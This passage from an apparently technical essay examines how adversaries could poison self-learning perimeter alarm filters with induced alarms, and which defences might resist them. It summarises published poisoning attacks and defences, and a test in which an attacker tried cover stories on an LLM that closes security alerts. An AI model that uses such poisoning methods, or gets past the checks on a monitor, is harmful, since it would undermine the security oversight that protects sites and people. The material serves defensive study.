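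A frozen filter also cannot follow the seasons. Grass grows, animals change their routes, and a new sensor gives different readings from the old one, so nuisance alarms return. If the change is equally likely to come at any time between two updates, the average number of extra alarms before the filter catches up is

extra alarms = new alarms a day × days between updates ÷ 2

For a change that adds three alarms a day, the choice looks like this:

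| When the filter updates | Average extra alarms | What an adversary can teach it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 a day, until the cause goes away | Nothing |
| Once a year, after review | About 550 | Whatever reviewers fail to notice |
| Every three months, after review | About 140 | Whatever reviewers fail to notice |
| After every dismissal | Few | Whatever operators dismiss |

At 45 seconds per assessment, 140 extra alarms take less than two hours of an operator's time. A perimeter with so few alarms gains little from a filter that adapts every day, so supervised retraining every few months seems better. The case for daily adaptation is stronger for a radar that produces hundreds of extra alarms a day, because operators could not wait three months for relief.

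In supervised retraining, staff check the new labels, developers train a candidate filter, and someone approves it before use. At ten alarms a day, three months produce about 900 labels. If a tenth are unexplained and each takes five minutes to review, the work takes about eight hours. Reviewers can also run the old and new filters on the same recorded alarms and look at each one that only the new filter would hide, so they judge events instead of thousands of internal values.

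Reviewers will see the same empty fence that the operators saw, but they will see three months of alarms at once. Thirty alarms from the same few metres look more suspicious in a list than one alarm does on a wet night. Reviewers would lose that advantage if they only confirmed each dismissal separately.

### Labels that need a cause

Learning from dismissed alarms is dangerous mostly because the filter records "nobody came in" as "harmless". A stricter system would use an alarm as a harmless example only if somebody had identified its cause, such as a fox on the video or a loose panel that a technician then fixed. It would keep unexplained alarms separate, and would neither learn from them nor hide similar ones. An adversary who stayed hidden could then set off any number of alarms without adding a training example.

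The NRC's rules on accounting for weapons-usable nuclear material offer a partial precedent. In that setting, an alarm means that some material may be missing. A site can treat the alarm as resolved if a clerical or computational error clearly caused it, if the site identifies another cause, or if it substantiates that no material is missing. An alarm filter should also require a cause, but it should not accept proof that nobody entered as a substitute. Proof that no material is missing is enough for accounting, but someone may have tested the fence without entering.

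The drawback is that false alarms from failing equipment would keep reaching operators, because nobody can see their cause. This is arguably an advantage, since it is more important to have a technician check the equipment than to filter out its alarms. An adversary could still try to stage a visible, innocent-looking cause, but would have to do so in front of a camera. No experiment has tested such labels against deliberately triggered alarms. The best indirect support is Ozbek and colleagues' finding that attacks labelled as normal harmed detectors more than random errors did.

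People with more time can also provide better labels. In Huang and Zhu's control-room design, operators pass suspected attacks to a second tier of analysts, whose in-depth findings improve the rules that sort alerts. But these analysts never see dismissed alerts, which would include induced alarms.

Limiting how much one zone or one week can contribute to what the filter learns adds further protection. Kloft and Laskov's proofs show that such limits can work in principle, because an attacker who controlled a small share of the data could move their detector only slightly. Suppose that each zone can add one harmless label per pattern a week to the simple counting filter, and that the site stages one matching intrusion in each zone every week. The share of that pattern's labels that are harmless would stay at half, so the filter would never hide the pattern. The limit would also slow the filter's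 learning about real nuisances such as foxes, so a site might apply it only to alarms whose cause nobody has confirmed.

### Published defences against data poisoning

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tested a defence that trains a spam filter with and without each new message, and discards the message if it causes too many mistakes on known examples. Their attacker sent emails full of ordinary words so that the filter would learn to block legitimate mail. The defence identified all of these emails without rejecting ordinary spam. It failed against an attack aimed at one particular future email, because the damage did not show up on the known examples.

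Induced alarms resemble the attack that got past the defence, since they prepare the filter for one future intrusion. They may even seem to improve the filter, because a filter that hides more alarms scores better when nearly all the test examples are dismissed alarms. The defence could work if the test examples included staged intrusions similar to the one the attacker plans. Developers would also have to test labels in batches, such as a month of alarms from one zone, because a single alarm may have too small an effect to notice.

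Robust estimation reduces the influence of unusual data instead of removing them. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues used it in *Antidote* to protect the kind of detector they had poisoned in their boiling frog experiment. They replaced variance, which a few extreme values can inflate, with a less sensitive measure of spread. Poisoning that badly distorted the original model had little effect on the new one.

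Methods like this assume that most of the data have not been manipulated, which may be untrue for a rare alarm pattern. The 36 induced alarms in the counting example would be only about 1 per cent of a year's alarms at the hypothetical site, but 90 per cent of the 40 recorded outcomes for their pattern. A robust method applied to that pattern would treat the two real intrusions as the outliers.

Data sanitization removes suspicious examples before training. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008), in *Casting out Demons*, trained many small models on short periods of network traffic and combined their votes to decide which data looked abnormal. If an attack appears in only a few periods, most of the models are trained without it and will flag it as abnormal. An attack that continues through most of the periods, such as one induced alarm a night, would corrupt most of the models. Sanitization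 can also fail against an attacker who designs data to pass it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, got past several common methods. They raised a spam filter's error rate from 3 to 24 per cent by adding 3 per cent poisoned data.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates poisoning that damages a whole model from targeted poisoning, which is aimed at a few chosen cases. By this division, induced alarms are targeted poisoning. The taxonomy lists sanitization and robust training as defences against the first kind. It describes targeted poisoning as notoriously hard to defend against, and recommends recording where the data came from and controlling who can change them.

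*AI Data Security* (2025), joint advice from US security agencies and their partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, concentrates on protecting data. It recommends tracking where data come from and using checksums and digital signatures to reveal unauthorized changes. These measures would make it harder for a dishonest insider to alter old labels. They would not expose an induced alarm, because a real sensor produced the record, an honest operator labelled it, and nobody has changed it since. The advice also covers data drift, the gradual change in a system's inputs over time, but a slow series of induced alarms could easily pass for drift.

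Guidance for perimeters has a similar gap. SINTRA's *Adversarial attack prevention and mitigation report* (2026), from a project on AI for protecting ports, airports and other infrastructure, describes the poisoning of training data as an insider or supply-chain risk, which leaves out an adversary at the fence. The project does recommend tamper-proof logs and human approval of critical responses, and warns that slow manipulation can go unnoticed when alerts lack clear explanations. These are sensible design choices, but the project presents them as recommendations, not as results from attacks on a working site.

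### Intrusions that every update must still detect

A site can record the raw sensor data from staged intrusions and replay it through each new version of the filter. If the new version hides any of the intrusions, the site does not put it into use. Replays take little work once the recordings exist, and a site that also records its weekly tests would add about 50 recordings in a year, covering every season.

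Bowen and colleagues already recommend a performance test whenever someone modifies a system, with the results compared against those of the original acceptance test. They also recommend new acceptance tests whenever the alarm display's software changes. If a site applied the same rule to retrained filters, a filter that updated itself every night would need a test every night, which is another reason to retrain less often.

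Comparing each version with the original matters because small declines can add up over successive updates. Suppose a filter gives staged intrusions a suspicion score, and the site accepts an update if the score falls by no more than 5 per cent from the previous version. After 12 accepted updates, the score could have fallen by 46 per cent (1 − 0.95¹²). A comparison with the acceptance test would reveal the decline long before the score reached the cut-off for hiding an alarm.

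Chen and colleagues' results support the idea. Their filter had a rule of this kind, and for one type of threat it caught far more of the later cases than two methods without the rule. It still missed some, although nobody was attacking it. The main objection is that a fixed set protects only against intrusions like those in the set. Developers may also tune the filter until it passes, without making it better at anything else. A site can reduce both problems by regularly adding new approaches and withholding some recordings from the developers.

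### Limits on what a filter may hide

A site can limit the damage a filter could do after learning the wrong lesson, instead of trying to prevent it from learning that lesson. Canale tested this approach against a simulated adversary. In his complete system, fixed rules send every alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more straight to analysts. A language model, Gemini 4, evaluates the rest and can close an alert only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9.

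Across three simulated company networks, this system passed 61 per cent of the attacks to analysts, with 5.8 false positives a day. Its fixed rules guaranteed that 80 per cent of the detected attacks reached an analyst, whatever the model's output. The other 25 cases depended on the model, which closed none of them. An attacker who kept rewriting a cover story failed in all seven cases.

These results are encouraging, but the samples are small. At 95 per cent confidence, zero failures in 25 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 11 per cent, and zero in seven with a rate of up to 35 per cent. On three new simulated networks, the model closed four attacks. When Canale tested the system on attack types held out from its tuning, the system detected only 17 per cent of them, so the limits on the model could not make up for what the earlier stages missed.

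At a perimeter, a comparable rule might prevent the filter from hiding any alarm near the most sensitive buildings, or any alarm that two different sensors raise together. A less strict option is to lower an alarm's priority instead of hiding it. Bowen and colleagues expect alarm displays to rank events and let operators take them out of order, so a low-priority alarm would still wait for a person. Both options give operators more alarms to close, and they may learn to close the low-priority ones without looking.

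Limits of this kind should also apply to software that judges the sensors. At the Port of Kemi, SINTRA combines two camera views of the same fence with microphones and with vibration and approach sensors, so an intruder who avoids one sensor may show up on another. The project's reporting platform also gives each sensor a reputation score. If a sensor shows signs of tampering or failure, such as frozen pictures or drifting calibration, its score falls and the system isolates or ignores its data. This makes sense against a hacked camera, but it could help an adversary who tries to make a healthy sensor look faulty, because the system would do automatically what the guard in Athens did by hand. A safer design would keep showing alarms from a sensor with a falling score while arranging extra cover and a technician's visit.

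### Finding and reversing a mistake

Random review sends a sample of the hidden alarms to a person. If a filter hides nine of the ten harmless alarms a day at the hypothetical site, operators see one a day. Showing them a tenth of the hidden alarms raises that to 1.9, but a hidden intrusion still has only a 10 per cent chance of reaching them. Sampling is much better at finding a repeated error. If the filter has wrongly hidden 30 alarms with a person in view, operators have a 96 per cent chance of reviewing at least one.

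A site with so few alarms could review all of them the next morning, which at 45 seconds each would take about seven minutes. That would be too late to stop an intruder, but it could reveal a bad filter before anyone exploited it. Busy radars produce too many detections for this, so their operators would have to review only a sample. In both cases, reviewers should mark an empty scene as unexplained, or the review will only add more wrong labels.

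Expiry dates deal with exceptions that remain in place after the reasons for them are gone. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran describe a rule that detects the deletion of important scheduled tasks on Windows computers. Upgrades of Microsoft's Defender software kept triggering it, so a maintainer exempted all machine accounts and wrote down why. The exemption was reasonable, but neither the rule nor its history indicates when to reconsider it. With an expiry date, the exception would end unless somebody renewed it.

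Busy staff may renew every exception out of habit. To prevent this, a site could let each exception lapse for a few days and see whether the nuisance alarms return, with extra staff available if many exceptions end together. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also suggest first reviewing exceptions that cover a lot and that an attacker without special access could satisfy. At a fence, this would mean an exception that covers a long stretch and depends on something an outsider can cause or wait for. Their study shows that exceptions persist without a review process, but it did not test whether expiry dates solve the problem.

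When a review finds a mistake, staff need a record of how it happened and a way to undo it. Bowen and colleagues recommend that operators be unable to delete saved events, and the eCFR requires plants to keep superseded records for at least three years. Useful records for a filter would include every past version, the raw sensor data, and each label with its time, zone, operator and evidence. Storing all the raw data from a busy radar may be expensive, but without it nobody can check what the filter hid.

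Restoring an earlier version of the filter is quick, but it leaves the bad labels in the training data, where the next update will learn from them again. Staff therefore have to find and remove the suspect labels before retraining, and may have to check months of data if the induced alarms went unnoticed for that long. The older version will also show nuisance alarms that the newer one had correctly learned to hide, so the alarm station will need more staff until the corrected filter is ready.
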